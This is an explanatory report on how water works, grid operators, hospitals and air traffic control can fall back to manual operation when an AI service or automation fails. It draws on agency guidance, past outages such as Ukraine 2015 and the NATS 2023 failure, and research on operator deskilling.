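In a checklist for cyber incidents, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) tells water utilities to switch to manual operation if necessary, as part of their own emergency plans. A hypothetical water works that supplies 10 million litres a day illustrates what this might involve after an AI fault. A cloud AI service sets targets for chlorine and pumping every 15 minutes, and conventional controllers carry them out. One night, the service begins to lower the chlorine target for no obvious reason.

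The operator first has to confirm the fault, since the AI may be responding to a real change in the water. A test with a handheld meter takes a few minutes. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs using other sensors or their own senses. If the water leaving the works might be unsafe, the operator should immediately correct the dose or stop the flow, and look for the cause afterwards. In its checklist for cyberattacks, EPA advises against turning off or rebooting affected computers, because they may hold evidence. The advice suits an AI fault too, since engineers will want to know what data the AI received and what instructions it sent.

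Next, the operator freezes the set-points at values known to be good. The latest values may be faulty, so yesterday's are probably safer. The operator should freeze the chlorine target of two milligrams per litre rather than the speed of the dosing pump, so that the controller still adds more chlorine when more water flows through the works.

The operator can then isolate the AI system by withdrawing its permission to change settings and disconnecting it from the controllers. The operator freezes the set-points first because a controller that loses its incoming signal may fall back to a default value, which could be zero. If the AI keeps overwriting the frozen values, the operator has to block it first and check every setting immediately afterwards.

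Disconnecting the AI can cause new problems. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that industrial equipment often shares services with the office network, such as logins, clocks and file storage. If a plant cuts that connection without knowing this, its operators could be locked out of their screens. The Directorate also recommends monitoring the separation for as long as it lasts, in case somebody reconnects the networks by accident.

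A broken sensor may have caused the AI's mistake, so staff now compare the main instruments with handheld meters and gauges. If the instruments and controllers are sound, the switch is complete and the works is running on conventional automation, without staff having to drive anywhere.

If somebody has instead tampered with the controllers, the company must send staff to its sites, starting with those that will run out of water soonest. A tank holding three million litres, in an area that uses 10 million litres a day, lasts about seven hours without new supply. A tank holding 200,000 litres, in an area that uses two million litres a day, lasts less than two and a half hours, so staff should go there first. Attackers linked to Iran have already forced some US water systems into temporary manual operation, according to an undated EPA alert.

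At the works, a technician turns the dosing pump's switch from automatic to hand and works out the right speed:

chlorine needed per day = water flow per day × dose

Treating ten million litres of water a day with two milligrams of chlorine per litre takes 20 kilograms of chlorine a day. If each litre of liquid in the storage tank contains 125 grams of chlorine, the pump must deliver 160 litres a day, or about 111 millilitres a minute. The technician can check the pump's rate with a measuring tube and a stopwatch. If the water flow drops overnight to a rate of six million litres a day and nobody slows the pump, the dose rises to 3.3 milligrams per litre. Somebody therefore has to measure the water flow and the chlorine level regularly and adjust the pump each time.

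To pump by hand, one person watches the tank level and phones a colleague at the pump, who starts it before the tank gets low and stops it before the tank overflows. They might let the level vary more than an automatic controller would, to avoid starting and stopping the pump too often.

Throughout the night, staff write down each reading and each change, with the time and their name. The next shift needs to know what the settings are and why, and the company may later have to show that the water was safe. CISA recommends automatically logging an AI system's decisions under a separate identity. With such a log, staff can find every setting the AI changed instead of guessing which ones to restore.

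Operators hand control back in reverse order, from the local panel to the control room and then to the automatic controllers. Before each switch, the operator sets the automatic target close to the current value so a pump does not suddenly speed up or stop. The AI should return last. It could give advice for a few days while staff compare it with their own decisions, then regain control of one process at a time.

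### Why is a grid control centre different?

A water company's tanks hold hours of supply, which gives its staff time to decide what to do, but a grid has only seconds to balance supply and demand. When grid operators switch to manual control, they therefore leave protection and the fastest frequency response on automatic and take over the slower decisions. They can estimate demand from a similar day last year and telephone instructions to power stations. If they can no longer trust their screens, they can send technicians to substations to open and close breakers. The technicians must wait for instructions from the control centre, because closing the wrong breaker could electrocute a colleague or overload another line.

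The Australian Signals Directorate describes how a fictional electricity transmission company could disconnect its equipment in stages. The company first blocks remote workers, then staff who connect from elsewhere on its premises, and then all connections between the office network and the grid's control equipment. If the threat grows, it cuts less important links to other companies' control systems and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage.

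The plan is for cyberattacks, but it also shows when the company would lose its AI. A cloud service that gets live data through the office network would stop receiving it at the third stage. An AI model installed on the control equipment's own network would keep running even after complete isolation. If that model is the problem, isolation leaves it connected to the equipment it is damaging, so operators need a separate way to turn it off.

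Grid operators may also find it harder to fall back on older forecasting methods. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's demand for electricity depends on what its users and AI systems are doing, not on the weather or time of day. Stopping a large AI service could therefore cause an unusual drop in demand just as grid operators lost their AI forecasts.

### Why is a hospital different?

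Nurses and doctors already make the decisions in a hospital, and they mostly use AI to choose which patients to look at first. Most of the work has no set-point for an automatic controller to maintain. If a tool that predicts deterioration becomes unavailable, nurses can measure pulse, breathing and blood pressure and add up a conventional warning score on paper. Without the tool, they may notice some patients later or get fewer false alarms.

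Losing the electronic record is much worse for a hospital than losing its AI models. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their records, so one failure could disable both. Staff would then have to order tests on paper forms, carry results between departments and ask patients about their allergies and medicines. When the system returns, staff have to type the paper notes into it, and doctors may see incomplete histories until this is done. Unlike a water works, which must keep supplying drinking water, a hospital can reduce its workload by postponing operations and sending ambulances elsewhere, although diverting ambulances only works if neighbouring hospitals have not lost the same system.

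### What does the joint guidance recommend?

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. The agencies come from seven countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany.

The agencies recommend contracts that let operators decide when to disable AI features. They also recommend that operators plan how to bypass or replace an AI system, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's accuracy drops too far. Setting thresholds beforehand is sensible because operators then don't have to argue about them during an emergency.

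The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Safe states differ by sector, so the agencies do not define one for every case. A pump's safe state might be off, but stopping every pump in a town would create another emergency. The agencies therefore ask operators to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human involved, and say that AI such as large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

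Putting a person in charge does little good if they have no time to act. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, trouble can escalate before operators notice. They suggest safety thresholds and independent sensors that bring a person in when something looks wrong, but even that is too slow for tasks that take less than a few seconds. For those tasks, people have to decide in advance what the AI may do and install conventional equipment that enforces those limits.

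The guidance does not specify how long an operator should be able to manage without AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a three-month target for the related problem of isolation, in which operators should be able to disconnect vital systems from other networks while maintaining critical services. A cloud AI service would be unavailable throughout. The water company with 30 pumping stations might find 126 people for a weekend, but it would need working conventional controllers to last three months.

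## What does running infrastructure by hand cost?

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of running infrastructure by hand after an AI service was halted. The cases here began with cyberattacks or faults in ordinary software. They are good evidence of how much work people can do without automation and how long recovery takes, because both should be similar whatever stopped the automation. They are weaker evidence of how much would break, because attackers often wipe computers and damage equipment to slow the repair.

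### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine. They opened breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The intruders also wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not have closed those breakers remotely even with working screens.

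Crews went to the substations instead, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 15:30, cutting power to 80,000 customers, and had reconnected everyone by 18:56.

If all 225,000 customers had been without power for the full three to six hours, the loss would have been 675,000 to 1.35 million customer-hours. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, because the blackout was short and affected a very small share of consumers. It adds that the companies probably saw the attack's severity as high or critical.

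The companies took much longer to recover than their customers. When the US government published its alert on 25 February 2016, two months after the attack, all three were still working under "constrained operations". Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, found that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. None of these accounts gives the cost in wages. Keeping one person at each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations day and night would have taken about 126 people, the same as for the water company with 30 pumping stations.

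The companies were lucky with the weather. Kyiv averages about -2°C in December, but Sobczak and Behr report that temperatures in much of the country rose above 10°C that day. Hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators, and many Ukrainians had lived through years of electricity rationing. The same six-hour blackout could have been far more dangerous in a cold city whose residents had never needed to prepare for one.

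A SANS analyst had seen many power companies temporarily lose their control systems without any customer losing power, because breakers stay in position until somebody or something moves them. The blackout in Ukraine happened because the intruders used the controls to open the breakers. A local power company that lost only an AI service for its control room would therefore probably keep supplying its customers, though it would be slower to deal with the next fault. But SANS also warns that companies more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large areas by hand.

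### Britain's air traffic failure

The best-documented case is a software fault at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, its flight-planning software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a navigation point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The software treated one as the other and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut down to avoid giving controllers false data. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. Both were out of action within about 20 seconds.

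The software normally processed about 800 flight plans an hour at busy times. Staff could process about 60 an hour by hand, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The control centre had only seven terminals for typing in plans, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

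The controllers' system still held data for the next four hours of flights, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating flights already in the air, which left little time for planes waiting to take off. NATS told the review that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours before NATS has to restrict flights.

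At 11:00 NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. NATS began to ease the restrictions at 15:24, once the software was working again, and lifted the last of them at 18:03.

Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. Manual operation therefore kept aircraft safe, as NATS had designed it to, but it could not keep most of them flying. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. At 150 to 180 passengers a flight, the cancellations would be roughly 1,700 to 2,000 flights.

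The failure cost airlines about £65 million. Including losses to passengers, airports, insurers and others, the total was probably between £75 million and £100 million, though the review could not measure those other losses accurately. Some of the harm is hard to express in money. A disabled passenger returning from Portugal could not get the wheelchair she had booked, and needed four days at home to return to her normal level of medication. Other passengers could not reach medicines they had packed in their suitcases.

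### How can a four-hour fault disrupt several days?

Unprocessed flight plans pile up in the same way as the hypothetical insurer's claims:

queue = (arrivals per hour − manual capacity per hour) × hours of outage

time to clear = queue ÷ (capacity per hour after repair − arrivals per hour)

If 800 plans arrive each hour and staff process 60, the queue grows by 740 an hour and reaches 2,960 after four hours. The highest rate in the review is about 900 plans an hour. If the repaired system works at that rate while 800 new plans keep arriving each hour, it can clear only 100 queued plans an hour and needs almost 30 hours to catch up.

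| Plans arriving per hour | Queue after four hours | Spare capacity per hour after repair | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,560 | 200 | 13 hours |
| 800 | 2,960 | 100 | 30 hours |
| 850 | 3,160 | 50 | 63 hours |

The queue in the last row is only about a quarter longer than the one in the first, but it takes almost five times as long to clear because the system has so little spare capacity. A service that normally runs close to its limit will therefore recover slowly even from a short failure.

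This is a simplified model. The computer might be able to process more than 900 plans an hour, fewer plans arrive at night, and airlines withdraw the plans for flights they cancel. The real backlog was passengers waiting for seats. Suppose an airline has 100,000 seats a day, sells 90% of them and cancels 40% of one day's flights. That strands 36,000 passengers, and with 10,000 empty seats on each following day, the airline needs nearly four days to carry them. If it normally sells 95% of its seats, it strands 38,000 passengers, has only 5,000 empty seats a day and needs more than a week.

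Recovery was slow even after NATS repaired its software, partly because aircraft were still at the wrong airports and crews had reached the legal limit on their working hours. Hotels near the airports had also filled up quickly. Extra flights from some airlines helped the last passengers complete their journeys by the following weekend.

In the model, doubling NATS's manual capacity to 120 plans an hour would have shortened the four-hour queue by only 8%, while repairing the software an hour earlier would have shortened it by 25%. To achieve the same 25% reduction by hand, NATS would have needed to process 245 plans an hour, which would take about 29 terminals instead of seven.

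NATS calculated that about 200 more staff could provide 80% of the software's capacity during the seven busiest months of the year. They would cost £10.75 million a year, or about £108 million over ten years. The review identifies two very serious equipment failures at NATS, in 2013 and 2023. Over a decade, the extra staff would cost about as much as one failure on the scale of 2023, and would reduce the damage from such a failure but not eliminate it. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The review accepted that this much manual cover was not worth the money, and asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to delay or reduce restrictions.

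A faster repair might have cost very little, and an earlier call to the software's manufacturer could have saved more flights than dozens of extra typists. The engineer who had to restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

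NATS had limited financial reasons to prepare for such a failure. Its penalties for delays cannot exceed 1.25% of the costs on which its regulated income is based, while the airlines bore most of the £65 million. Passengers were not entitled to fixed compensation, because the authority considered the failure an extraordinary circumstance outside the airlines' control. An AI provider could be in a similar position if its contracts limit what it owes customers for an outage.

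### Running an aluminium company on paper

Manual operation can keep factories running for weeks, but how well they run depends on what they make. On 19 March 2019 ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

According to Norsk Hydro's public updates, its aluminium smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that shapes the metal into parts for customers was affected most, because its plants needed order details that were on the locked computers. A week after the attack, that division was producing at 70% to 80% of its normal rate, except for its building-systems business, which was almost at a standstill.

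Norsk Hydro estimated the cost in the first half of 2019 at 550 million to 650 million Norwegian kroner, much of it from lost sales. More than half of the total came from the last two weeks of March, so the daily cost fell as staff found ways to work and the computers came back, although the company needed months to recover fully.

An AI halt would not lock a company's order files, so a factory with conventional automation would probably lose much less than Norsk Hydro did. But the effect could be similar if the factory could reach its orders only through an AI agent and nobody knew another way to retrieve them.

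### Did patients die because hospitals lost their computers?

The strongest evidence that working without computers can kill people comes from hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2023) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare American hospitals hit by ransomware with others. Hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

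The comparison with other hospitals helps rule out explanations such as a bad flu season, and patients already in hospital when the attack began could not have chosen to avoid it. The study cannot show which missing system caused the deaths. Doctors may have lacked test results, medication records or working equipment, and an AI halt might affect none of these.

After the Synnovis attack, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Investigators found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

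A disruption at one hospital can also strain others nearby. In 2021, ransomware disrupted a hospital group in San Diego. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examined two nearby emergency departments that the attack had not hit and found that ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled.

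The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 hit many hospitals on the same morning. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully and colleagues, 2025) reports disrupted services at about a third of the more than 2,200 American hospitals it covered. The researchers measured the services over the internet from outside the hospitals, so the study does not show how many patients were harmed.

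### When manual operation is cheap

A water company with simple equipment may be able to switch to manual operation with little visible effect. In September 2024 Arkansas City, a small city in Kansas, found a cyberattack on its water treatment works and began running the works by hand as a precaution. The city said the water remained safe and supply was not interrupted. It did not publish the cost of the extra staff time, and the case is little guide to what a large works would spend over several months.

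Airports had a harder time in September 2025, when ransomware disabled check-in software from the American company Collins Aerospace. Airlines at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check in many passengers by hand. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of its departing flights on the third day. An airport may not have enough desks and staff to check in everyone by hand before their flights leave.

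### Which costs grow fastest?

These cases differ in what people lost, as well as in how much.

| Case | Lost output | Extra labour | Errors and injuries | Damaged equipment | Slow restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Crews sent to substations | No deaths in the published accounts | Wiped computers and ruined communication devices | Months of manual or restricted operation |
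| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Large fall in output of shaped aluminium | Work on paper, then rebuilding computers | None reported | Locked computers | Months |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | Flights cancelled for 300,000 passengers | Typing plans, then days of rebooking | No safety incidents, but some passengers became ill or went without medicine | None | Nearly a week |
| Hospitals after ransomware | 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week | Paper records, then typing them in | More deaths among patients already in hospital | Locked computers | Often weeks |
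| Arkansas City water, 2024 | None reported | Staff running the works by hand | None reported | None reported | No published figure |

Of these costs, equipment damage applies least to an AI halt, though it could still occur if a faulty AI damaged machinery before anyone stopped it, or if a sudden halt left a machine in an unsafe state. Lost output, extra labour and slow restarts apply more, because they depend mainly on how much of the machine's work people can do.

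Waiting grows much faster than the length of an outage. In the air traffic model, the queue rises steadily until the repair and then falls steadily to zero, so its average length is half its peak. The total waiting time is therefore:

total waiting = ½ × longest queue × (hours of outage + hours to clear)

With 800 plans arriving an hour, 60 processed by hand and 900 after the repair, the results are:

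| Length of outage | Longest queue | Time to clear | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,480 plans | 15 hours | 12,400 plan-hours |
| 4 hours | 2,960 plans | 30 hours | 49,700 plan-hours |
| 8 hours | 5,920 plans | 59 hours | 198,900 plan-hours |

Doubling the length of an outage quadruples the total waiting, because twice as many plans wait twice as long on average. Cutting an hour from a long outage therefore prevents more waiting than cutting an hour from a short one. If an AI halt created a similar queue, ending it after four hours instead of eight would prevent three-quarters of the waiting.

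Other costs jump when the outage passes a limit. A pilot can fly after a two-hour delay but may have to go home after a six-hour one, and the flight then needs a new crew. A town has water until its tank is empty, and a passenger with three days' medicine is safe until it runs out. An average cost per hour doesn't show these jumps. If the air traffic failure cost £90 million and lasted six hours, it averaged £15 million an hour, but the first hour probably cost far less because NATS had not yet restricted any flights.

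The cost of extra labour grows more steadily, at least until staff become exhausted or the company has to pay overtime. Some costs are almost fixed. A company that has to rebuild 10,000 computers after an attack pays about the same for that work whether its factories stop for a day or a week. People also get better at working by hand, as the falling daily cost at Norsk Hydro suggests. Whether a long outage costs more per day than a short one depends on which of these effects is stronger. The daily cost is more likely to rise in hospitals and transport systems, where people cannot wait long and spare capacity is scarce.

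### Which cases go unreported?

Governments tend to investigate failures that disrupt hundreds of thousands of people, not a factory that loses a little production while running by hand for an afternoon. The published cases therefore probably make manual operation look more expensive than it usually is. Arkansas City, where the switch went well, is a partial exception, but the public knows about it because of the cyberattack, and the city had little reason to publish a detailed account.

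The record is also biased in the other direction, because companies that handle a crisis badly have good reasons to say little about it, while Norsk Hydro earned praise for its openness. E-ISAC and SANS note that victims very rarely publish their internal technical records, and that the Ukrainian companies and government shared more than anyone had after earlier confirmed attacks of this kind. Even so, the American team that investigated relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently. Companies that lost control for longer, or whose crews made dangerous mistakes, may be missing from the record.

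Official inquiries can also lack basic information. The British airlines refused to help the Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers survey passengers on the affected flights, and the authority had no power to make them hand over the data. Some airlines cited data protection, and one called such research a distraction. The reviewers had to rely on interviews with 42 people affected by the failure, so they could describe what passengers went through but not how common the worst experiences were.

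## Can staff still take over from automation?

Ukraine's power companies restored supply within hours in 2015 because they could still send out people who knew how to work a substation by hand. A company that has relied on automation for years may be unable to do this for any of three reasons, which need different remedies. It may have nobody to send because it has stopped employing or training people for the job, its staff may have forgotten how to do the work, or they may remember how but not know what the plant is doing when they have to take over.

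Most of the research is about conventional automation, such as autopilots and plant controllers. The most direct evidence on AI comes from studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and their findings conflict.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. They need more skill than usual to handle a failure, but automation has removed the daily work that would have kept them skilled.

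Bainbridge drew on studies of operators moving an industrial process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the process moved smoothly to the target. Inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Suppose a higher chlorine dose takes 20 minutes to show on a water company's meter. An experienced operator raises the dose once and waits. Somebody out of practice sees no change after five minutes, raises it again, and later has to cut it because there is too much chlorine in the water. While the chlorine level is swinging, the operator cannot tell whether the plant is still faulty or the correction was wrong.

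Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result, which is hard to replace with classroom teaching. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand. More than 40 years later, nearly all of those staff must have retired.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge. If a provider warned operators half an hour before stopping an AI service, they would have time to learn the plant's state, but not to regain forgotten skills.

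Watching a screen does not keep people well informed either. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and they can write numbers in a log without noticing them. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a chlorine pipe starts to leak, the controller speeds up the pump and the reading stays normal. The operator may notice only when the pump reaches its maximum speed, by which time the leak is large.

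Bainbridge argues from small studies and examples and does not measure how much skill people lose. One example suggests that operators valued their skills. At one automated plant, they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there.

### What happens when automation fails in an experiment?

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, until it failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions afterwards. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from doing the work to watching it. An experiment like this is too short to show how skills fade over months or years.

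A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as a higher degree if it did more of a particular step, or if it also took over later steps, such as choosing an action. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and zero if there is no consistent relationship.

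| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and left people performing worse when it failed. Five experiments found that more automation reduced people's awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

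The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure probably comes from fewer than six experiments. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a water company that wants its staff to be able to take over should let them choose at least some of the chlorine and pumping targets, though an AI system could still show them the trends.

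This finding may not hold. The participants in all but four of the experiments were students. The researchers also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations do not show how large the losses were. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace, and would rather build knowledge by studying those workplaces.

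### Does AI make doctors worse at finding polyps?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI can help by marking possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

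*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

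Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before. The size of the drop, six percentage points, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

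However, the patients and the workload had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the one after. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

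The results from days with AI also suggest that something else changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI usually raises the detection rate, so either the patients or the working conditions had probably become less favourable. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those centres had had a few lucky months before the AI arrived.

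If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the results surprised him. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (October 2026) classed the finding as an early signal that needs further testing.

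### The follow-up studies

The most useful follow-up comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, which does not require laboratory tests.

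| Doctors | Colonoscopies without AI | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, 19 very experienced | 1,443 | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, 6 experienced | 2,120 | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, 7 less experienced | 1,154 | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either Norwegian group. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, because some doctors with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

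The Norwegian result does not rule out a smaller loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points. The Polish interval starts at 1.6 points, so a loss of two to five points would fit both studies, though they measured slightly different things. The Norwegian averages could also hide a short dip, which would matter for the first patients seen after a sudden halt to AI. If a doctor's rate fell by six points for the first 20 colonoscopies without AI and then recovered, the average over 100 would fall by only 1.2 points.

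A Japanese study is more reassuring about long-term use of AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them.

A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are often large enough to see without AI, so such a big difference may mean that the patients were less well matched than they seemed.

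All these doctors had learned the job before the studies began. The Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. The studies therefore cannot show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 13 Canadian doctors, found that doctors early in their careers relied on the AI more, while most of those late in their careers chose to stop using it. This is a concern because, in a hospital with that pattern, the doctors best able to work without AI would also be the closest to retirement.

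### What about pilots?

In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and compare the result with aviation. They cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

Automation can also help pilots think ahead while they fly. Bainbridge cites research in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot probably left them free to think about the emergency. An operator who loses an AI service during a crisis may therefore have to do extra work by hand and have less attention for the crisis.

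### Which remedy restores what?

| What is missing | How it might show at a water works | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The operator overcorrects the chlorine dose | Regular practice by hand or on a simulator | Better displays |
| Awareness | The operator does not know that a pump has been struggling for an hour | Clear displays, and time to study them before taking over | Practice on its own |
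| People | Nobody is free to go to the pumping stations | Keeping posts and training new staff | More practice for those who remain |

Bainbridge preferred to maintain manual skills by having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. An operator who did this for 20 minutes a shift and worked 220 shifts a year would get about 73 hours of practice, while two eight-hour days on a simulator would give only 16. But faults are rare in a normal shift, so the operator would seldom practise dealing with one. A simulator can present rare faults but not ones that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. People can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

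In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend similar practice for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, since a good combined figure could hide a decline in unaided skill. They add that doctors who search less for polyps may put the effort into other parts of the examination, which does no harm as long as the hospital can still manage without the AI.

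There is little direct evidence that such refresher practice works. None of these colonoscopy studies compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who did not. The Polish centres came close to testing this by accident, because their doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused their decline, frequent work without it was not enough to prevent it.

Practice may work better when people can see their mistakes. Bainbridge notes that people working by hand often get enough feedback within seconds to correct errors. An operator who adds too much chlorine will eventually see the error on the meter, but a doctor who misses a polyp may never find out. Practising on recorded examinations with known answers could give doctors that feedback.

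To keep staff aware of what the plant is doing, displays should show the target as well as the current value, and warn of unusual changes even while the automation is coping with them. Bainbridge also thought automation should fail obviously, because a controller that slowly gets worse is harder to catch than one that stops and sounds an alarm. The most important readings should come from instruments wired directly to the control panel, because a computer display may fail along with the automation. However, Bainbridge wondered whether people would learn less about a plant if a display was so clear that they hardly had to think.

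Neither remedy replaces staff who have left. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez describes, AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its radiologists' hours by the same share and then lost the AI, it would have only 56% of the hours it needed. Scans would pile up even if the remaining radiologists had kept their skills. New radiologists take years to train, so the programme would have to keep more radiologists than it normally needs or accept screening fewer women during a long halt.

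### When the old way was worse

Staff who once knew a job well can sometimes recover the skill quickly, because they are relearning it, and this is easier when they see results within minutes. Norsk Hydro's daily costs fell after its 2019 cyberattack, which is consistent with staff relearning skills, although its computers were also coming back. A company could reasonably accept some loss of skill in work that can wait a few days, but it should be more cautious where the first hours are dangerous.

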